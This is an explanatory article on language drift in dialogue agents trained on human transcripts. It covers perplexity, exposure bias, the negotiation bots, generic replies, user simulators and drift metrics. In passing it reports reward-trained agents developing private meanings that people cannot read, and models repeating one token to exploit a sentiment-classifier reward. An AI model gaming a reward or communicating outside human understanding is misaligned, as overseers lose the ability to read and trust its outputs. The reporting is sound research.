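# Language Drift in Dialogue Agents Trained to Imitate Human Transcripts

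## What it means to train a dialogue agent on human transcripts

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. One way to build one is to collect transcripts of human conversations and train a statistical model to predict, piece by piece, what the people said. The trained model writes replies the same way, using each piece of text it produces to help predict the next. The research chatbots of the 2010s and today's large assistants both start from some version of this procedure.

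An agent trained on human transcripts may repeat a phrase until its turn ends, contradict what it wrote two turns earlier, or produce strings that no person would write. Researchers call such departures from human language "language drift". Drift has several causes, some of which have little to do with imitating people, and telling them apart takes a little arithmetic.

### Predicting the next token

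Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model can represent a rare surname that never occurred in its training text by building it from smaller tokens. Given the text so far, called the context, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After the context "So long and thanks for", its hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

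In a dialogue, the context is everything both speakers have said, sometimes with private information added, such as what the agent is trying to obtain. A reply is a string of tokens, and the chain rule of probability breaks its probability into one factor per token. For a three-token reply to a context $c$:

$$P(w_1, w_2, w_3 \mid c) = P(w_1 \mid c)\; P(w_2 \mid c, w_1)\; P(w_3 \mid c, w_1, w_2)$$

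The chain rule of probability is exact, so a model that predicts only one token at a time still gives a definite probability to every possible reply. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, which come from a person during training and from the model during use.

### Human contexts in training, the model's own in use

Imitation training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the tokens people produced more probable. At each position, the training program gives the model the human text up to that point and finds the probability the model assigns to the next human token. It then computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The program always continues with the human token, even if the model gave another token a higher probability.

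Statisticians call this maximum likelihood training, and always supplying the correct history is called teacher forcing. This training is also a form of behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats the context as the situation the expert faced and the next token as what the expert did.

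Suppose one person in a transcript asks "Which one can I have?" and the other answers "take the book". In this example, each word is one token, and we leave out the marker that a real system would add to end the turn. The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

| Human token | Context supplied | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | the question | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| the | the question, then "take" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
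| book | the question, then "take the" | 0.20 | 1.61 |

"Take" has a low probability because there are many ways to begin an answer. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.008 for the whole reply. The losses add up to 4.83, an average of 1.61 per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{1.61} = \left(\frac{1}{0.008}\right)^{1/3} = 5$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. If further training raised the probability of "book" to 0.39, the perplexity of this reply would fall to 4.

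In their draft textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only when the models use identical vocabularies. If "book" in the example is split into two tokens, and the model gives the second a probability of nearly 1 once it has the first, the reply still has a probability of 0.008. But perplexity is now calculated with a fourth root, so it drops to about 3.3 even though the model is no better. The text must also be new to the model, since a model can memorise what it trained on. Under these conditions, perplexity does track how well a model uses context. On 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

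No model of conversation can reach a perplexity of 1, because people answer the same question in different ways. If $P$ is the distribution of human replies to a context and $\pi$ the model's distribution, the expected log loss of a whole reply $r$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\left[-\ln \pi(r \mid c)\right] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable people are, and training the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities differing from the human ones, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Imitation training aims to reduce this extra loss. Arora and colleagues therefore subtract the entropy from their loss, so that a perfect imitator would score zero.

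When the agent is in use, there is no human reply to consult. In free-running generation, the model produces its probabilities, a decoding rule picks a token, the program appends that token to the context, and the cycle repeats. A simple decoding rule takes the most likely token, which would turn "So long and thanks for" into "So long and thanks for all" every time. Another rule draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would come up in about 44 of 100 runs and "that" in about 8.

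Suppose the model randomly samples a second "the" after "take the". It must then predict the next word from "take the the", which hardly any transcript contains. The perplexity of 5 doesn't measure how the model will behave there, because it was calculated only on contexts written by people. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that because training resets the context to human text at every step, the model gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much damage this mismatch between training and generation, known as exposure bias, does in practice.

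### What counts as drift

Linguists have studied drift in human languages, the gradual change of a language among its own speakers, since the early twentieth century. In work on artificial agents, drift means movement away from human language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, classify this drift by which aspect of language has changed. Their agents played a game in which a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes and a listener had to pick the one described.

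Some messages were malformed, such as one that began "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. Others were grammatical but used words with the wrong meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. The subtlest failure was in use, when a speaker that could only choose among captions written by people sent "Mike has a hat" although the sentence was true of both pictures. A human listener could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener agent chose correctly because the two agents had trained together and settled on some private meaning for the sentence. Nobody reading that message would have noticed anything wrong with it, so a definition of drift has to cover meaning and use as well as form.

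*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. It defines drift as the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, averaged over human prompts. This is the second term in the equation above, the part of the loss that imitation training reduces.

Sullivan and Koller then prove that if the loss on a fixed body of text never rises during training, drift stays below a finite limit. If the only requirement is that expected reward for correct final answers doesn't fall, drift has no limit, because that reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded. The finite limit can still be high, and they state explicitly that a reward leaves room for drift but doesn't cause it by itself.

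Their definition also gives little weight to occasional gibberish. Suppose a model answers exactly as people do 90% of the time and writes gibberish the other 10%. It still gives every human reply at least 0.9 times its proper probability, so its drift is at most $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. A user would consider the drift much larger. The definition is therefore better suited to a proof about limits than to detecting an agent that occasionally writes nonsense.

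Drift can also build up on two timescales, which are easy to confuse. Drift over training grows as updates change the agent's parameters. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured it with two translation programs, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. Both first learned from human translations. Further training then rewarded the first program only for the quality of the German.

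The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same process as a slow loss of syntax and meaning, although it happened quickly in the translation experiment.

When a model drifts within a conversation, its parameters stay fixed and only the context grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, told several models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, then pressed them over eight turns to be chattier and more personal. At each turn they measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model used as the standard. The divergence fluctuated around roughly 15 for the larger of two Llama models and 17.5 for the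 smaller, rather than growing steadily.

Eight turns is a short conversation, and a standard taken from another model represents good behaviour more than human language. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that errors must accumulate without limit. But the level itself can matter. In a ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026), a method for steering a model's style scored 0.75 by the last turn, while a variant trained with earlier conversation in its context stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

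Starting a new conversation is a rough way to tell whether drift comes from the accumulated context or from changes to the agent's parameters. It clears the context, but parameter changes carry over into every later conversation.

### Four possible sources

Some researchers use the term more narrowly. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) ties language drift to the coupling of supervised language learning with reinforcement learning, that is, with training on a reward. For dialogue agents this leaves out too much, since models that have never received a reward also repeat themselves and lose the thread. There are at least four places to look for a cause:

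1. An imitator that copies people imperfectly makes an error, the error enters its context, and its next prediction starts from text unlike the transcripts.
2. The decoding rule can spoil reasonable probabilities, since always taking the likeliest token makes for generic and repetitive text, while unrestricted random draws now and then pick an odd word from the great mass of improbable ones.
3. A discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell the agent's replies from human ones, can steer the agent towards whatever the classifier accepts, whether or not people talk that way.
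4. A reward for results, such as a good bargain or a correct answer, pays for the outcome and leaves the wording free to change.

These categories can overlap. Sullivan and Koller mention models that learned to repeat the same token when a sentiment classifier supplied their reward, so the classifier's judgement was itself the result being rewarded. A single agent can also be open to several of these problems at once. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages in training a present-day assistant: it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then to predict good responses to instructions, and finally to produce the kind of response that people prefer. The first two stages use the log loss from the worked example, and the last uses reinforcement learning or another reward-based method. If such an assistant starts writing strangely, knowing that it once learned from human text does very little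 to identify the cause.

The best-known case of chatbot drift came from the fourth source, the reward for results, though people often attribute it to imitation. In 2017, Facebook's bots made headlines with lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Lewis, Yarats and colleagues reported in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) that agents trained only to imitate people wrote fluent English, and that the language diverged when the researchers trained both bargaining partners to increase their reward.

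## Training an agent to imitate human negotiators

Lewis and colleagues chose bargaining partly because success is easy to score. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and divide it by typing messages to each other. Each player has a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

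In one game the pool held three books, three hats and a ball. One player valued each hat at 2 points and each other item at 1, while the other valued each book at 2 and each other item at 1. If the first takes the hats and the ball and the second takes the books, they score 7 and 6. When a player signals that they have a deal, both separately enter who gets what, and if the entries differ, both score zero. After ten turns they may also end the game without a deal, in which case both score zero.

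The researchers recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 15 cents per dialogue plus 5 cents for a perfect score. They collected 5,808 dialogues, about 80% of which ended in agreement. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with an average of 7.6 words per turn. The researchers set aside 526 dialogues for testing, using combinations of pool and values that do not appear in the training data.

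### From transcript to training example

Each dialogue became two training examples, one from each player's side. An example starts with six integers, which give the number of each kind of item followed by its value to this player. For the player who liked hats, they would be 3, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1. Both players' messages follow, each marked as written or read by this player. The example ends with six more integers for how many of each item each player received. The other player's example has the same messages, but the markers are swapped and the values at the start are different.

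The model is a recurrent network. It processes one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the dialogue so far. At step $t$ the network computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}\left(h_{t-1},\, [x_{t-1}, h^g]\right)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $x_{t-1}$ represents the previous token and $h^g$ is a summary of the player's six starting integers. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a formula whose learned "gates" control how much of the old state survives each step. Feeding in $h^g$ at every token, instead of only at the start, helps the network learn how wording depends on what the items are worth. The network calculates the next token's probabilities from $h_t$. After the last message, other recurrent networks pass over the whole dialogue in both directions, and a set of classifiers predicts the deal.

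Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g) \;-\; \alpha \sum_j \ln p(o_j \mid x, g), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The first part is the usual log loss on the dialogue's tokens $x_t$, with the starting integers $g$ as extra context. The second is the log loss on the six integers $o_j$ of the final deal, at half weight. Neither part includes the players' scores, so training gives a transcript the same weight whether the player being imitated gave away nearly everything or took all 10 points.

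The network had no pretraining on other text, so it learned all its English from these dialogues, which contain about 290,000 words by the averages above. It writes a message by sampling tokens until it draws an end-of-turn marker. The sampling temperature is 0.5, which favours likelier tokens by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them.

### Fluent, and too quick to settle

The imitator's perplexity on the test dialogues was 5.47. This is low partly because the game is small and partly because the researchers replaced every token that occurred fewer than 20 times with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easier to predict than the rare words it replaced. Predicting whole messages was much harder. When the model ranked all 2,083 distinct human messages in the test set by probability, the message a person had sent came 522nd on average.

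Lewis and colleagues also had the imitator bargain with a copy of itself, and 76% of the messages it produced appeared word for word in the training data. Some copying is natural in a game where people keep typing "deal", and there is no comparable figure for people, so it's hard to say how much of the copying is excessive. The researchers read the messages that weren't in the training data and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English sentences in isolation, though this doesn't show whether they made sense at that point in the conversation.

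The imitator then negotiated with people on Mechanical Turk, who believed they were bargaining with another person. It averaged 4.7 points and they averaged 5.8, counting a failed negotiation as zero. It reached a deal 76.5% of the time, close to the human rate, but in those deals it averaged 6.2 points and its partner 7.6. Its conversations with people averaged 5.3 turns, compared with 6.6 for conversations between two people.

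The imitating agent reached a deal even more often against its copy, 87.9% of the time, but only 49.6% of those deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would have given one side more without giving the other less. The figure for deals between people was 76.9%. So besides giving in, the imitators missed trades that would have helped at least one side and hurt neither. Versions that Lewis and colleagues trained or ran to maximise the score bargained harder.

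One possible reason an imitator would accept too readily is that accepting an offer usually has a higher likelihood than any particular counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something else. Chatbots of the same period had a similar problem, replying "I don't know" too often.

### Why bland replies come out on top

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, then searched for its most likely replies. The top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". "I don't know" was also the top reply when they asked for a name. The phrase occurs in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which is frequent for a single phrase but not enough to make it the best answer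 to every question.

Suppose, for example, that the transcripts contain 100 different questions, all equally common. For each question, 10% of people answer "I don't know", and the other 90% divide evenly among six answers that fit only that question. The table gives the probabilities that minimise the log loss for three models, which differ only in how well they distinguish the questions.

| | Distinguishes all 100 questions | Narrows the question to two | Can't distinguish them at all |
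|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each specific answer that fits | 15% | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| Likeliest single reply | a specific answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Random draws that answer the wrong question | 0% | 45% | 89.1% |

When the model is uncertain which question it is answering, it has to spread its probability over answers to several questions, so each specific answer becomes less likely. "I don't know" does not become less likely, because it fits every question. Uncertainty between just two questions is enough to make it the most likely answer.

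Each of these models still gives "I don't know" exactly the share it has among human replies, so a program that drew replies at random from the model would produce it 10% of the time. It dominates only if the program always picks the likeliest reply. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) attributes generic replies both to their frequency in the data and to beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability replies. Drawing replies at random would cure the dullness of a weak model, but it would have the drawback shown in the bottom row of the table.

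A perfect imitator can have the same problem if the question is open-ended enough. If the 90% were spread over 90 specific answers, each would have a probability of 1%, and "I don't know" would be the most likely reply. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an extreme example in which a scientific paper has 2<sup>100</sup> equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. A perfect model's most likely output would then be a bad text, although random sampling would produce one only once in a trillion tries.

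Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most likely outputs of real models. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model not trained to follow instructions, the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer, as expected from the argument.

In the bargaining game, "deal" is a generic reply, like "I don't know". It fits almost any reasonable offer, while counter-offers can take many forms. Lewis and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature that favours the more likely ones, which may be one reason their agent settled so readily.

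Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, deliberately made a translation model's output duller by randomly re-pairing a growing share of its training sentences. The model translated English into German, a task in which the source sentence largely determines the meaning of the output. With the correct pairs, its translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones. This fell to 92.6% with 75% of the pairs shuffled and to 74% with all of them shuffled, and the variety of words fell too. A dialogue model with the same design wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones.

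This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the pairing changed. But most of the damage came in the last step, where the source no longer gives any information about the target. Real conversation is much less random than that, so something else may also contribute to dull replies.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, split the log loss of a reply into one part for choosing its words and another for ordering them. The more replies a message has, the less probability the model can give to the words of any one of them, so it favours words that many replies share. The ordering part then depends mainly on grammar and very little on the message. The derivation treats the words of a reply as independent, so it explains a tendency toward dull replies but doesn't prove that a given model must produce them.

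### Early remedies

Li and colleagues left training alone and changed how the program scored candidate replies. Their rule subtracts a reply's general log probability, weighted by a number $\lambda$, from its log probability given the message:

$$\text{score} = \ln p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) - \lambda \ln p(\text{reply})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this amounts to dividing one probability by the other. In the middle column of the table, "I don't know" scores 1, which is 10% divided by 10%. A specific answer that fits the question scores 50, which is 7.5% divided by its 0.15% average over all questions, so the rule chooses it. On Twitter conversations, the better of two versions of the method raised the number of distinct word pairs from 10.7% to 27% of all the words generated. The rule can also penalize fluent sentences, because they too have a high general probability. The simpler version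 tended to pick ungrammatical replies until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words.

To clean the data, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, calculated the entropy of the replies to each utterance in DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday conversations. An utterance that always gets the same reply has an entropy of zero, and one that gets two replies equally often has an entropy of one bit. "What did you do today?" therefore has a higher entropy than "What color is the sky?" They also calculated the entropy of the utterances that come before each reply, which is high when the same reply follows many different utterances.

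Removing every exchange with entropy above one bit in either direction cut 12.2% of the data. A weakness of the method is that about 87% of utterances score zero, mostly because they occur only once. Csaky and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar sentences, so that "how are you" followed by different names would count as one utterance. Models trained on the filtered data gave more varied replies, according to automatic measures, but the researchers left extensive human evaluation for later.

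Wu and colleagues had already warned that large-scale filtering makes training harder and can reduce the variety of replies. Filtering also changes whom the model imitates, because it removes things people do say, such as "I don't know" or questions about what the other person did today.

Present-day assistants rarely answer a question about age with "I don't know", but their replies are still alike in other ways. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) looked for recurring sequences of tactics in replies to people seeking support. One short template fitted between 88% and 92% of the replies from three language models, and 61% of the replies from people. Those models were trained on much more than imitation, so the worked example may not explain this result.

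### Models trained to play the user

Researchers now rarely build a conversational imitator from scratch, and instead fine-tune an existing language model on logs of people talking to chatbots. The model usually learns to write the assistant's replies. Some recent models learn to write the human's messages instead, because developers want simulated users for testing and training their assistants. Developers usually instruct an assistant to act like a user, but assistants imitate users poorly.

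In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built such a model, UserLM-8b, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336 English conversations, and split these by user so that nobody's messages appeared in both training and testing. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted. The model learned to predict every user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special token where the user had stopped replying. The researchers kept the summaries vague on purpose, because the model would mostly repeat a detailed one.

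UserLM-8b reached a perplexity of 4.33 on new users' messages. The assistant version of the Llama model it was built from scored 21.40, so imitation training made a large difference. UserLM-8b's generated text was also closer to people's than GPT-4o's was. Word variety in opening messages measured 94.6% for UserLM-8b, 94% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o acting as a user. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, gave UserLM-8b's messages an 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

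GPT-4o also tended to drop the user's role. When the assistant in the conversation said it was unsure and asked for help with a quiz question, GPT-4o stayed in the user's role 39% of the time and otherwise started answering, while UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time. Naous and colleagues got better results when they started from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, than when they started from a model already trained as an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also argues for base models, on the grounds that instruction training narrows the range of what a model writes.

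Other work finds the same contrast between prompted assistants and people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on 165 customer-service-style tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when things went wrong. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, 94% to 99% of samples from three prompted models lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences, compared with 12% for a model trained by imitation.

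A model can sound human without keeping track of the conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model on DailyDialog and asked two annotators to choose between its replies and the real ones. The annotators preferred the model's replies 47.25% of the time, up from 36.5% before training and close to an even split. But some fluent replies ignored what had just happened. When a child was ill, the model, playing the mother, suggested that the child go to the doctor, apparently alone. Another reply asked where a runaway cat had gone, although the previous turn had already addressed that.

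*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, found the same combination of natural wording and losing track of the conversation. Each simulated user had to explain a task to an assistant, with the task broken into up to seven pieces of information. The table compares the paper's imitation-only model with GPT-5.6-Sol acting as a user and with real WildChat users.

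| | Imitation only | GPT-5.6-Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task information conveyed | 76.0% | 79.7% | 96.0% |
| Conversations that at least one of three detectors took for human | 68.2% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Turns with no task information | 18.6% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Turns that only repeat earlier information | 31.8% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Median words per piece of information | 54 | 83 | 34 |

People often repeat themselves, and the imitator does so at nearly the human rate. But it wanders off the task, and models of this kind sometimes copy their instructions or an earlier message word for word, or switch to the assistant's role partway through a message. Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it avoided these errors, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the task and passed for human. The share of the imitator's conversations that were valid fell from 85% for tasks with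 one piece of information to 3% for tasks with seven, while the share for real users stayed above 80%. The finished model, UserLM-2.0, adds rewards to imitation training and reached 13% on those longest tasks.

Simulators that imitate real users have proved useful for training assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained identical assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with an imitator of WildChat users beat the original assistant 58% of the time. One trained with a role-playing model won 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

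How closely imitators seem to match people depends on the judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 360 people pairs of messages, one from a real user and one from a model. The judges mistook the imitation-trained model's message for the real one 49% of the time in chatbot conversations, which is close to chance, and 41% of the time in Reddit discussions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as good as these judges at finding the real message in most of the comparisons. The classifier that Gul and colleagues trained to recognise their imitator did better still. It gave the imitator's conversations an average probability of 25% of being real, while such classifiers gave real conversations 96%.

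## Checking whether an agent's language has drifted

People and trained classifiers detect different faults in an agent's language, and both can accept a sentence that is good English but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Checking for drift therefore requires several measures, and it helps to know how each one can fail.

For a fair comparison, a tester gives the same contexts to people, to the agent from before the training suspected of causing drift, and to the current agent. Both versions of the agent use the same decoding rule, because changing the rule changes the text even if the parameters stay the same. The tester then scores the form of the replies and checks whether the words fit what they describe and whether a person can act on the replies. The tester runs the same tests on the human replies, because the target for most of these scores is the human value rather than the highest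 or lowest possible one.

### Form, meaning and use

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure in their picture game. In structural drift, messages become less grammatical or less fluent. In semantic drift, words no longer match what they describe. In pragmatic drift, a person would take a message to mean something different from what the speaker relies on the listener to understand.

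One study measured structural drift by computing the log probability of each message under a separate language model. The average was −8.6 for a speaker that had only learned to write captions, and −442 for one that then trained on reward alone. For semantic drift, the study used a language model that also took the picture into account, and measured each message's overlap with captions people had written for that picture. The overlap in three-word sequences was 0.30 for the first speaker and zero for the second.

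Agents can still succeed at their task after semantic drift. One of the translation programs that Lee and colleagues trained began writing "punk" for "child", doing so in 15 of the 35 cases where the human-written English had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, but the second program, which translated the English into German, had learned the substitution and could still produce the right German.

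Also rewarding the first program for fluent English did not fully restore the meaning. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for matching a photograph of the scene, fluency fell slightly but the English became closer to the human translation, with BLEU rising from 21.63 to 23.65. On fluency alone, the version with the less accurate English would have ranked higher.

Pragmatic drift can only be detected with a listener. Lazaridou and colleagues compared how often people and the speaker's own training partner picked the right picture, when guessing would be right half the time. They also tested a listener agent that had learned from human captions and had never trained alongside the speaker.

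| How the speaker learned | Training partner | Separate listener agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with no human language | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captions only, with reward used to choose among candidate messages | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker with no human language communicated almost perfectly with its partner but could not communicate with people. Success with a training partner is therefore poor evidence that an agent's language is still usable. The separate listener's score was within five points of the human result in each case, so it can substitute for people when they aren't available.

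People also fail when a message is garbled, so a gap between the partner's success and people's doesn't prove that the drift is pragmatic. Limiting the speaker to human-written captions isolates pragmatic drift. With this limit, as training changed more of the two agents' parameters, the partner's success rose from 88% to 96% while people's fell from 92% to 88%.

### Perplexity, repetition and diversity

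During training, perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human text. To check the agent's own output, a tester instead measures how well a model of human text predicts the agent's replies.

Very low perplexity is a bad sign. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), the language model GPT-2 continued web pages and then scored the results. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Always choosing the most likely token gave 1.50, because the text fell into loops and each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Unrestricted random sampling gave 22.73. A tester can tune several decoding rules to match the human value and still get incoherent text.

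Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, also found that perplexity could not reliably distinguish gibberish from readable English, in this case in models that listen and talk at the same time. Under GPT-2, a readable passage that began "Hello, what's up?" had a perplexity of 68.9, while one containing "of many of of of of a of four of of" had 3.5. No perplexity cutoff separated the two kinds of speech across 2,750 one-minute stretches, and scoring with two newer language models worked no better.

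Loops are easier to catch by counting. The usual score takes every run of four consecutive words and calculates the share that are repeats:

$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{number of four-word sequences}}$$

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a passage that had already appeared in it. A model that continued Wikipedia articles for 100 words at a time scored 0.442 when it always chose the most likely next word, compared with 0.006 for the human text. One continuation that kept returning to "We're going to crash" scored 0.787.

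People repeat themselves too, so the score needs a threshold. Kim and colleagues calculated the score over windows of 32 words and counted a model as repetitive only when two windows in a row reached 0.30. One window that scored 0.31 contained the phrase "You can just kind of get away" three times.

The score is of little use for a single short reply, because a four-word sequence can't recur in fewer than five words. It also misses an agent that gives the same answer in every turn, unless the window extends across turns. And it can't detect an agent that gives everyone the same bland reply, because that repetition appears only across conversations.

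To check whether an agent's language has become repetitive, a tester has to compare its replies with each other. A common measure, which Li and colleagues introduced in their work on dull chatbots, is the number of different word pairs in a set of replies divided by the total number of word pairs. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) also applies this measure to single words. The ratio tends to fall as the set grows, because common pairs recur, so the sets being compared should be the same size.

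Another measure, Self-BLEU, is the average overlap between each text and all the others in the set, so a lower value means more variety. In the GPT-2 experiment, human text scored 0.31 and text generated by always taking the most likely token scored 0.50. Text from unrestricted random sampling scored 0.28, making it more varied than human text by this measure, but some of that variety was nonsense, such as an invented animal called the "umidauda" in a passage about stranded whales.

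Vocabulary counts can mislead in the same way. When Lee and colleagues trained their program on reward, the number of different English tokens it used rose from 2,867 to 3,197, slightly more than in the human translations. But the program was repeating itself within sentences, and the number of different tokens per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2.

A more demanding test is to train a new language model on the agent's output and measure that model's perplexity on human text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls this reverse perplexity. If the agent has stopped saying some of the things people say, the new model predicts those parts of the human text badly. The test needs enough output to train a model, and a high reverse perplexity doesn't show whether the agent's text was narrow or just bad.

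### Training a classifier to find the difference

In principle, one classifier could replace all these scores. Suppose half the replies come from people and half from the agent. With $P$ for the human distribution and $\pi$ for the agent's, the probability that a reply $r$ to context $c$ came from a person is

$$\frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r \mid c) + \pi(r \mid c)}$$

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the best possible classifier answers "human" whenever the probability that a human wrote the text exceeds one half. Its error rate reaches 50% only if the human and agent text distributions are identical, so it would detect both gibberish and missing variety. But nobody knows that probability, and a classifier that learns from examples may pick up only the most obvious differences.

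Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, trained classifiers on 250,000 GPT-2 texts for each decoding rule and the same number of human texts. When GPT-2 sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens, the classifier was right 88% of the time and people were right 64% of the time. When it sampled from its whole vocabulary, the classifier's accuracy fell to 79% and people's rose to 71%. Cutting out unlikely words removes errors that people notice, but it makes common words too frequent, which a classifier detects easily.

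The classifiers also did poorly on text generated with a different decoding rule from their training text. One trained on text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step was right only 43.8% of the time on unrestricted samples, which is worse than guessing. A tester who changes the agent's decoding rule therefore has to retrain the classifier or check that it still works. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) supplies test data from 37 decoding settings for this check.

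The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent's language is human-like because a classifier fails to detect it. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots on film subtitles and trained a classifier to distinguish the chatbots' dialogues from human ones. Each chatbot's score was the classifier's error rate, so 50% would mean the classifier did no better than chance. An imitation-trained chatbot scored 4.9% when it always chose the most likely token and 37.2% when it sampled randomly.

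By this measure, changing the decoding rule had closed most of the gap between the chatbot and humans. But the researchers read the sampled replies and found that some were irrelevant, incoherent or ungrammatical. The chatbot answered a line about doctors testing Sammy's response to conditioning with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". That reply scores zero for repetition because no four-word sequence in it occurs twice.

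The researchers therefore added a second test, in which a classifier had to distinguish the chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human utterances. The classifier succeeded 94.5% of the time when the chatbot chose the most likely token, but only 67.9% of the time with random sampling. So the sampled replies were hard to tell from real answers and also from remarks unrelated to the conversation.

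Li, Monroe and colleagues also devised four control tests for the classifier itself. In each test, the classifier learns to separate two sets of dialogues for which the correct result is known in advance.

| First set | Second set | Accuracy of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances put together as dialogues | 100% |
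| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with each reply replaced by the line that followed it | 100% |

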